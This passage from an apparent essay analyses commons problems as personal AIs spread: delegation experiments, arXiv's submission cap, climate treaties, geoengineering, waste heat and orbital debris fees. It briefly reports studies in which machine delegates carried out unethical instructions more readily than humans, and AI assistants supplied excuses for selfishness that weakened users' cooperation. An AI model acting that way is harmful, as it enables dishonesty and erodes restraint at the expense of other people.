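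*CoopEval* (2026) compares such contracts with repeated play, reputation and mediators. A mediator is a program that publishes in advance what it will do in every situation, so agents can safely let it act for them. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposes a design and the group chooses one by approval voting, in which agents can vote for as many proposals as they like. *CoopEval* treats finding a good design as the critical task. The experimenters enforce the chosen contract, which outside the experiment would require a court or some other enforcer.

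### People who let an agent play for them

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that act for real people. Groups of six played a game modelled on problems such as climate change. Each player started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

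A player who gives a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the others make up the difference, but can expect only 4 if they don't. Each player therefore wants the group to succeed but would like the others to pay for it.

Some participants played for themselves. Others either chose one of five simple agents to play for them or set the rules for their own agent, and then could only watch.

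| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

People tended to choose agents that helped the group. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't give in to temptation or retaliate when someone lets them down. But the sample is small, and if delegation made no difference, the groups that delegated would still outperform those that played for themselves by at least this much about one time in six. Payoffs were also more unequal with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

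A larger experiment found that delegating could make groups less successful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 460 people played in groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. In the first game, 84% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 59% of those that programmed agents. When players could choose between only three amounts, the groups with agents paid in more on average but were no more successful. Some went far over the target, which gained them nothing, while others fell short.

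These agents followed fixed rules and could not talk to each other. A more capable AI could ask the other AIs how much they planned to give, then contribute exactly the missing amount in the last round. The failures may therefore come from the agents' limitations rather than from what people wanted. After a failed first game, people who had programmed agents raised their contributions, while people who had played for themselves lowered theirs.

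But more flexible agents do not necessarily make people more cooperative. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes the first results of a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, in which some participants write the prompts for a language model that plays for them. Delegating to an AI made people more generous in a game where one player decides how much to give another, but it reduced cooperation in the other three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves.

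*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a broad goal than when they had to specify each action. Machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did. A personal AI would mostly receive broad goals, so its user might never have to spell out the harm it does to others.

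AIs can also influence what their users want. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants to 1,283 people who played similar games in small groups. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that supplied excuses for selfishness had a larger and much longer-lasting effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI that helps its user reflect could weaken their restraint more easily than strengthen it.

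### Small groups and small stakes

GovSim's lake is a favourable case because only five agents share it. Suppose *n* agents fish there for *T* months, and all but one keep to a fair share of 50/*n* tonnes a month. The remaining agent can take everything that is left in the first month, which is 50 + 50/*n* tonnes. If it keeps to its fair share instead, it gets 50*T*/*n* over the whole period. Taking everything is better if

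50 + 50/*n* > 50*T*/*n*, which simplifies to *n* > *T* − 1

Over 12 months, a selfish agent does better by holding back if it is in a group of ten, but by grabbing if it is in a group of twelve. Among eight billion people, the lake would have to last more than 600 million years before holding back became the better choice. This calculation exaggerates the temptation to pollute the atmosphere, which nobody could use up alone, but it fits an unclaimed asteroid better. Success in a group of five is therefore weak evidence that billions of AIs would cooperate.

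The agents in these games are also unusually alike. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with a single model in each team, which makes it easier to isolate what the researchers are testing but leaves out differences in ability. It uses models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. GovSim's original agents all have the same rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, which is closer to a world where some principals are much more powerful than others.

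The stakes also differ. A language model loses nothing when simulated fish die, and people in a laboratory risk only part of their payment. None of these experiments gives many people their own capable AIs and has those AIs share a resource the people need. The games can show which instructions and rules change behaviour, but not how much people would lose if each directed their own AI.

### Two papers a month

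AI agents already share some real resources. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, mentions open-source code, public databases and computing power. People who use AI to write papers also share the time of the volunteers who check submissions to arXiv, the free repository of scientific papers.

Submissions in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. Some authors also divide one study into several papers.

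Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers to arXiv in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that October. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. We can't tell from a single month how many papers arXiv would have received without the limit, but the limit clearly did not stop the growth.

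A limit on each person does not limit the total. If 50,000 people each submitted two papers a month, arXiv would receive 100,000 a month without anyone breaking the limit. The limit also applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

The limit may still have helped the moderators, because the number of submissions does not show how long they took to check. If the limit mainly stopped the few people who were sending in many poor papers, it could have saved a lot of checking even as the total rose.

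arXiv has other ways to control access. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced that it would ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-written work. It also plans to use the time that the limit buys to improve its moderation tools. If better tools let each volunteer check twice as many papers, they would make up for about two years of growth at the recent pace.

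## The atmosphere as a test

Unlike arXiv, the atmosphere has no gatekeeper, and the wind spreads whatever people add to it around the world. Governments have tried to limit two kinds of pollution that spread this way. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but carbon dioxide emissions are still near their record high.

### The ozone treaty and the climate treaties

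Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls.

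The climate treaties have achieved less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left that agreement twice.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Fewer than twenty companies made most of the supply | Billions of people burn fuel or clear land |
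| Substitutes | Ready within a few years at modest cost | Cheap for electricity and cars, expensive for steel and long flights |
| Trade penalties | Members stopped trading in CFCs with non-members | None in the Paris Agreement, though the European Union has begun to charge for the carbon in some imports |
| Monitoring | CFCs have no natural source, so new emissions stand out | Forests and oceans release and absorb far more than people emit |

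The United States, the biggest user of CFCs, had little reason to wait for other countries to cut them. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country joined. There is no tragedy of the commons when an actor's own share of the damage it causes is larger than its gain.

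Smaller countries bore less of the damage they caused, so they needed another reason to join. In the earlier example of a thousand people, each person gains a net 9.9 from the harmful action. A penalty of 10 would stop them. So would a clean substitute worth 9.95, because switching to it loses 0.05 of the benefit but avoids 0.1 of damage to oneself. The Montreal Protocol combined both remedies. A country that stayed out lost trading partners, and more of them as membership grew. The companies that made CFCs could also sell substitutes, and a ban created a market for those substitutes. Rich members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

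Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although no country admitted making it. They used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Personal AIs could help with some of this by inventing cheaper substitutes and tracing pollution to its source. But they could also take away the advantage of having few producers. If any household's AI could run a small chemical plant, inspectors would have millions of sites to watch instead of a few dozen factories. A treaty like the Montreal Protocol would then depend much more on substitutes that people would prefer even without a treaty.

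### Emissions in 2026

Fossil fuels will produce about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Part of the drop is due to the war with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

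That is about 5.3 tonnes for each of 8.2 billion people. They can emit only another 150 billion tonnes, or 18 tonnes each, before warming reaches 1.5 °C, so the average person will use up their share in less than four years.

Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Clean technology caused much of this slowdown. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. China, which produces 32% of fossil emissions, accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid. When solar panels are cheap, people can buy them to save money, without a treaty or any concern for strangers. But cheap substitutes have not yet produced a lasting decline in emissions, and a loyal AI would still choose fossil fuels wherever they cost its principal less.

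### What AI data centres add

The data centres that run AI are still a small part of the problem. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's demand. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a lower figure of 447 terawatt-hours for 2025 and a forecast of 565 for 2026.

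The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035. That would be 2% of emissions from the world's power stations, and less than 1% of today's fossil emissions. Much of the increase would come by 2030, by which time the agency's latest annual outlook projects a 70% rise (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

Better efficiency has not reduced AI's total electricity use. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but data centres built for AI still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people use AI, and they give it harder work. Making a video or completing a long task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. As each task gets cheaper, people have more reason to use a personal AI for tasks that were not worth the cost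 before.

AI also affects emissions through the rest of the economy. The IEA calculates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. But economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

### Whoever wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to others. Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space, creates the opposite problem. The usual proposal is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms reflective particles. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C over the next two years.

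Geoengineering would cost far less than moving to a low-carbon economy, which would take around $1 trillion a year according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026). Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate of about $8 billion a year for enough geoengineering to offset this century's projected warming. He calls this a free-driver problem because anyone who can afford the cooling can impose it on everyone else.

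Suppose Alice wants to cool the planet by 0.5 °C, Bob by 1 °C and Claudia by 2 °C. Weitzman assumed that too much geoengineering is worse than too little, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Each degree too much therefore costs a person 3 units, and each degree too little costs 1:

| Cooling | Alice's loss | Bob's loss | Claudia's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
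| 0.5 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 °C | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 °C | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 7.5 |

If cooling costs nothing and nobody can undo it, Claudia adds particles until she gets her 2 °C. This is the Nash equilibrium because Alice and Bob can't reduce the total. It is also the worst outcome in the table. The three would have lost less than half as much if nobody had cooled the planet.

Weitzman proposed a vote in which any increase in cooling needs three-quarters of the votes and any decrease needs only a quarter. All three would agree to go from zero to 0.5 °C. Bob and Claudia would then want more, but they have only two-thirds of the votes. If the planet were already 2 °C cooler, Alice's one-third would be enough to bring the cooling back to 0.5 °C. Either way, the vote settles on 0.5 °C, the best row. Weitzman proved that the vote always picks the best level when everyone has the same ratio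 of losses. He conceded that the proposal is almost surely naive, because states seldom accept binding votes.

Alice and Bob could instead pay Claudia to settle for 0.5 °C. She would lose 1.5, Alice would gain 4.5 and Bob would gain 2.5, so a payment of 2 would leave all three better off. But such payments reward anyone who can believably threaten to cool the planet, including people who do not want it cooler.

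### Who could do it

A serious attempt to cool the planet is still beyond almost everyone. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) finds that cooling the world by 1 °C by mid-century would require a hundred or more specialised aircraft. It concludes that only ten states could manage this, and that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars a year, several times Weitzman's figure. The think tank CFG considers it highly unlikely that one person could keep up such an effort, because it needs several airbases and at least the tacit approval of a government.

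Others expect the barriers to fall. Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* that large existing jets could release particles near the poles, though less efficiently and with more side effects. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025) proposes pumping material up a long hose, and estimates that designing and testing one would cost tens of millions of dollars. Hundreds of companies and even some rich individuals could afford that.

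*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) examines the proposal closest to a world of personal AIs, in which large numbers of people or campaign groups each launch small high-altitude balloons. Reynolds and Wagner concluded that this seems technically possible and affordable, and that states might find it too costly to control. If ten million people each sent up two tons of sulphur dioxide, the total would match Pinatubo's. Organising ten million volunteers is very difficult today, but capable personal AIs would make it easy.

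More people with the ability to act would also mean more extreme outcomes. Suppose the amount of cooling that people want follows a bell curve with an average of 1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If cooling is free, the person who wants the most sets the level:

| How many can act | Expected cooling |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 °C |
| 10 | 1.8 °C |
| 8.2 billion | 4.2 °C |

In practice, someone who wanted 4 °C of cooling would also have to pay for it, and their neighbours or their government would probably stop them, though the law might not. CFG notes that no treaty covers the deliberate release of particles into the stratosphere for peaceful purposes. In *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, Martin and Moore (2025) expect existing international law to be only a weak restraint.

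Private companies are already trying to cool the planet. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons that carry sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Luke Iseman, one of its founders, told Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". The company has enough cash for another 13 months, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Stardust, a better-funded rival, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

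More than 250 people met in Iceland in October 2026 to discuss interventions in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as deeply divided over money, governance and whether to go ahead. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue climate-intervention technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind.

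### Cancelling someone else's cooling

Alice might try to undo Claudia's cooling, for instance by releasing heat-trapping gases. Weitzman assumed this would be difficult. He expected "anarchy with an undefined outcome" if it were easy and free. Alice would warm the planet whenever it was more than 0.5 °C cooler, and Claudia would cool it again whenever it was less than 2 °C cooler. No temperature satisfies both, so there is no Nash equilibrium. If each measure cost a little, they would keep undoing each other's work until one ran out of money, and the rest of the world would live with the side effects of both measures.

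The ability to retaliate could also prevent the contest, because Claudia gains nothing from cooling that Alice will certainly cancel. And a threat to act alone may encourage cooperation. *The Geoengineering Put* suggests that other countries might agree on a joint programme to stop a desperate country from starting its own.

Once geoengineering has begun, stopping it is risky. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If someone who was offsetting 2 °C of warming went bankrupt or lost a war, most of that warming would return quickly. People who had never wanted the cooling might then have to pay to continue it.

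### Heat that clean energy does not avoid

Even if nobody burned fossil fuels, people could overheat the Earth by using too much energy, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how much warming this causes in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much.

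The warming, Δ*T*, follows from the balance between the heat the Earth receives and the heat it radiates into space:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

Here *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *T*₀ is the Earth's average temperature of 288 degrees above absolute zero. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3.

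Suppose people agreed to keep waste heat below 1 watt per square metre, a little over a third of the present greenhouse effect from human activity. They could then use 510 terawatts, or 62 kilowatts each:

| Power per person | World total | Heat per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kilowatts (today) | 20 terawatts | 0.04 watts | 0.01 °C |
| 62 kilowatts | 510 terawatts | 1 watt | 0.3 °C |
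| 1 megawatt | 8,200 terawatts | 16 watts | 4.7 °C |

A megawatt per person for AI would be a huge increase. Data centres now use less than 7 watts per person on average, and a human brain uses about 20. But someone could plausibly want a megawatt for an AI that runs factories, or that simulates 50,000 minds as efficiently as a brain runs one.

The formula probably understates the warming, because it ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, a megawatt per person would warm the Earth by around 12 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might be enough for biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and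 most other mammals.

One person's megawatt warms the Earth by only about a billionth of a degree, so a selfish principal has no more reason to hold back than anyone in the earlier example of a thousand people.

If energy use kept growing by 2% a year, as it typically has since about 1800, it would reach 62 kilowatts per person in around 160 years and a megawatt per person in around 300. AI could shorten these times considerably. If automated factories built more factories and power plants so quickly that energy use doubled every year, it would pass 62 kilowatts per person in under five years and a megawatt in under nine.

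Solar power uses energy that already reaches the Earth, but it still adds heat because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground and clouds would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and efficient panels add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity have to absorb four times as much, so they add 1.2 watts. To supply a megawatt per person, these panels would have to cover an area equal to about two-thirds of the world's land, even if no sunlight were lost in the atmosphere. Wind and tidal power may add no heat directly, but it is unclear whether they could meet such a demand.

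Warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide. Weitzman cites a calculation that a thousand years after emissions stopped, about 40% of the peak increase in carbon dioxide would still be in the air. Apart from the heat stored in the oceans, waste heat stops warming the Earth as soon as people turn off the machines, so a late agreement could still undo most of the harm. The agreement would also be fairly easy to enforce, since a megawatt machine is hard to hide from an infrared camera.

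People could avoid the limit by moving their machines off the Earth. A computer in orbit radiates its heat straight into space, and sending its results to Earth takes very little energy. Satellites that beam power to the ground would not help in the same way, because that power would still end up as heat on Earth. The factories and data centres that use the power would have to move too. As more people reached the limit on the ground, more of their AIs would compete for room in orbit.

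## Earth orbit as a test

Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, is vast and has no owner. But satellites there travel at about 7 km a second or more, and if one breaks up, its fragments keep moving about as fast, so even one a centimetre across can wreck a satellite. Companies have been filling the region with internet satellites since 2019, and several now want to put AI data centres there too.

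### How debris makes more debris

When two objects collide in orbit, they shatter, and each fragment can hit something else. The thin upper atmosphere slows debris until it falls and burns up. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA warned that collisions could eventually create fragments faster than the air removes them. Debris would then multiply even if nobody launched anything more. Engineers call this Kessler syndrome.

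There is a threshold because the number of possible collisions grows with the square of the number of objects, while the number that fall grows only in proportion. Suppose any two objects in a band of orbits have a one in a billion chance of colliding in a given year, each collision makes 1,000 fragments, and 2% of objects fall each year:

| Objects in the band | Collisions per year | New fragments | Objects that fall | Net change |
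|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| 40,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 3.2 | 3,200 | 1,600 | +1,600 |

This band slowly clears itself when it holds fewer than 40,000 objects, but above that number the debris grows faster every year. The example exaggerates the danger of small fragments, which rarely shatter what they hit into a thousand pieces.

The real threshold depends on altitude. Most debris below about 600 km falls within a few years, but at 800 km it can stay up for a century or more. Tracked debris is densest near 800 km, largely because China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test in 2007 and an American satellite hit a dead Russian one in 2009. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) note in *An Orbital House of Cards* that some researchers think Kessler syndrome has already begun. Its early phase would be hard to notice because the debris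 multiplies over decades to centuries.

So far, most debris has come from explosions and other break-ups that don't involve a collision. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counts almost ten accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, but only one or two of those each year leave long-lived fragments.

### Who bears the risk of another satellite

Suppose ten companies each have 1,000 satellites in the same band, and one of them adds another. If the new satellite hits one of the company's own, the company loses both. If it hits one of the 9,000 owned by rivals, which is nine times as likely, the company and the rival lose one each. The company therefore bears 55% of the expected loss from collisions involving the new satellite. In general, an owner with a share *s* of the satellites bears (1 + *s*)/2 of that loss.

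Debris from the crash threatens everyone's satellites, so the owner bears only a share *s* of the later damage:

| Share of all satellites | Share of the loss from direct crashes | Share of the later damage from debris |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite among billions | 50% | Almost none |
| A tenth | 55% | 10% |
| Two-thirds | 83% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

SpaceX is already in the table's third row. It has more than 10,000 Starlink internet satellites, about two-thirds of all working satellites in low orbit, according to SIDC's *What floats around comes around* (2026). This gives it more reason to be careful than a small operator has. But the table assumes that everyone's satellites are equally valuable and evenly mixed, and a large operator may not keep them that way. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine warn in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (2020) that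 such a company might protect its own fleet while deliberately putting more risk on competitors.

If billions of people each had an AI that could launch a satellite for them, everyone would be in the top row. They would still worry about losing their own satellite, but a loyal AI would have almost no selfish reason to take the debris into account.

### How crowded orbit is in 2026

ESA (2025) reported about 40,000 tracked objects in Earth orbit, including about 11,000 working satellites, and estimated that there were more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimetre. Judging by SIDC's figures, there were about 15,000 working satellites in low orbit alone by April 2026.

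Operators prevent most collisions by steering. Starlink satellites made roughly 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres in 2025, more than 800 a day, according to a SpaceX filing that DSHR's Blog (2026) describes. Thiele and colleagues asked how soon a collision would follow if all steering stopped. They treat satellites like molecules in a gas, so the expected number of collisions per second in a layer of space is

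½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

where

- *n* is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre;
- *A* is the target area that two satellites present to each other;
- *v* is their typical relative speed;
- *V* is the volume of the layer.

The busiest layer, 550 km up and 30 km thick, has some 3,600 satellites, or about two in every ten million cubic kilometres. With a target area of 300 square metres and a relative speed of 10 km a second, the formula gives one collision every 11 days. Counting dead satellites, debris and the other layers as well gives one every 5.5 days for June 2025. Thiele and colleagues call this figure the CRASH Clock.

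Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* gives values for other dates up to March 2026, and Universe Monitor's *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* (2026) adds one for May. The last column follows from them:

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a collision within 24 hours without steering |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
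| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

These times are somewhat short because the Clock counts any two satellites that pass within 10 metres of each other as a collision. With a distance of 4.8 metres, which is closer to the average size of the satellites, the Clock would have stood at about 11 days in May 2026, but the trend would be the same. The Clock does not measure how close orbit is to Kessler syndrome, since one collision would not by itself start a runaway chain of collisions.

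Losing control of every satellite at once is unlikely but possible. A severe solar storm, a cyberattack or a faulty software update could cause it. If one AI model came to steer most satellites, a single flaw in that model could have the same effect.

### A million data centres

A data centre in orbit can run on almost continuous sunlight, and its waste heat does not warm the Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, to approve up to a million of them. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that the company needs them to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity". According to the FCC (2026), SpaceX also called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

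A million satellites would be more than sixty times the number now working in low orbit. Another company, Starcloud, has applied for 88,000 orbital data centres, and the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026) has commented on its application. Nine companies, five of them American, have such plans, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026, the first approval of its kind. The satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would orbit between 500 and 1,002 km up, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted the company's debris plan for only two of the six altitude bands, both below 600 km. SpaceX must submit a final plan for the other four, which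 start at 686 km, before it puts satellites there. The FCC normally requires satellites to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wants to move some of the higher ones to other orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, and the FCC has put off that decision.

The FCC (2026) took the same approach to Starlink in January, when it allowed 7,500 more second-generation satellites, for a total of 15,000. SatNews (2026) reported that the agency put off a decision on another 14,988, which SpaceX wanted to place above 600 km. This caution makes sense, because atmospheric drag removes dead satellites and debris much faster at low altitudes than at high ones.

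The formula behind the CRASH Clock shows roughly how much a million satellites would depend on steering. If they were the size of Starlink's and moved uncontrolled and at random between 500 and 1,002 km, two would pass within 10 metres of each other about every three and a half minutes. Starmind's satellites would not move at random, and many might travel side by side, so the actual interval could be much longer.

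Even satellites that never collide have to come down. If each lasted five years, a full Starmind fleet would send about 200,000 a year into the atmosphere. In 2025, about 1,200 intact objects of all kinds re-entered. Re-entering satellites leave metal particles in the upper air. The environmental law group Earthjustice warns of damage to the ozone layer and has asked for a single review of the combined effects of all the proposed data centres. The FCC considers effects on the environment and astronomy to be outside its jurisdiction. A five-year rule can therefore protect one commons, Earth orbit, by moving part of the harm to another, the atmosphere.

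### What a fee could gain

Rao and colleagues built a model in which companies keep launching satellites as long as each new one pays for itself, regardless of the cost to their rivals. They fitted it to data on satellites, debris, collision risk and profits, and projected it to 2040. They then added an orbital-use fee. This yearly charge on each satellite works like Poole and Mackworth's tax on harm to others. It rose from about $14,900 in 2020 to about $235,000 in 2040, which is 11% of what the average satellite earned in 2015.

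In the model, the fee raises the long-run value of the satellite industry from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. When Rao and colleagues varied their assumptions within the range the data allowed, the value rose by a factor of 4.2 to 6.5 in 95% of cases. Much of the gain comes immediately, because companies stop launching into orbits that already hold too many satellites.

Rao and colleagues present these as order-of-magnitude estimates. A fee might now produce smaller gains than they projected, because their economic data end in 2015, before Starlink, and a company with two-thirds of all satellites already bears much of the risk it creates. But they also assumed that Kessler syndrome cannot happen, which makes the fee look less valuable than it may be.

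Better technology helped little in the model. Removing half of all debris every year for free would recover at most 9.5% of the value the industry loses without a fee, and in the worst case would increase the losses by about 3%. Safer orbits attract more launches until the risk returns to its earlier level, much as a fishery with more fish attracts more boats. Better collision avoidance did not remove the need for a fee either. AIs that steered satellites perfectly or cleaned up debris cheaply might therefore fill the orbits faster instead of making them safer.

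### Fees, bonds, caps and deorbit rules

| Rule | What it asks of operators | Main weakness | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital-use fee | Pay for each year a satellite stays up | Countries have to agree on the rate | No country charges one |
| Deorbit bond | Leave a deposit and get it back when the satellite comes down | Does little about crowding by working satellites | Proposals only |
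| Cap with tradable permits | Buy one of a fixed number of places | Someone has to set the total and share it out | No worldwide cap |
| Deorbit rule | Remove satellites soon after their mission ends | Others fill the space that this frees | Five years under FCC rules, 25 years in international guidelines |

A fee on launches would be simpler than a yearly fee, but it would encourage companies to leave old satellites up, since they have already paid. A bond corrects this by rewarding them for bringing satellites down. The FCC has long required a different kind of bond, which operators lose if they fail to launch on time, and this gives them an extra reason to fill their orbits.

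A cap could work as well as a fee if companies could buy and sell places under it. Rao and colleagues lean towards fees, following Weitzman's argument that a price works better when the cost of cutting back rises more steeply than the damage. But damage would rise very steeply near the threshold for Kessler syndrome. A cap would be safer there, because a fee set slightly too low could let the number of satellites pass the threshold. At present, a licence limits only one company's fleet, so the total can keep growing even if every company obeys, as it can under arXiv's limit on each submitter.

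Of the four, only deorbit rules are widely used, and the 25-year guideline is not binding. ESA found that 86–99% of satellites under a tonne that have ended their missions since 2020 were in orbits low enough to meet it without any effort. Only 57% of heavier ones will come down in time. A common target is a 90% success rate for disposal, but ESA says the rate needs to approach 100%. In a fleet of a million satellites, even a 99% success rate would leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit, as many as all the Starlink satellites there now.

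A 1972 convention makes countries liable for damage their satellites cause in orbit if the countries are at fault, but lawsuits do not solve the debris problem because it is very hard to prove whose satellite a small fragment came from.

### Filing first

The Outer Space Treaty stops countries from owning orbits, but they can reserve the radio frequencies that satellites need by filing a plan with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Whoever files first usually has priority, and later systems have to avoid interfering with the earlier ones. For geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above one spot on the Earth, a filing also reserves a position, called a slot. For low orbit, a filing describes where the satellites will fly, but others can use the same orbits.

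A filing costs far less than a satellite, so some countries file to hold a place. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 geostationary slots and later rented out some of those it obtained. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a private company. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Andrew Falle and colleagues counted filings made between 2017 and 2022 for over a million satellites, most of which will probably never exist.

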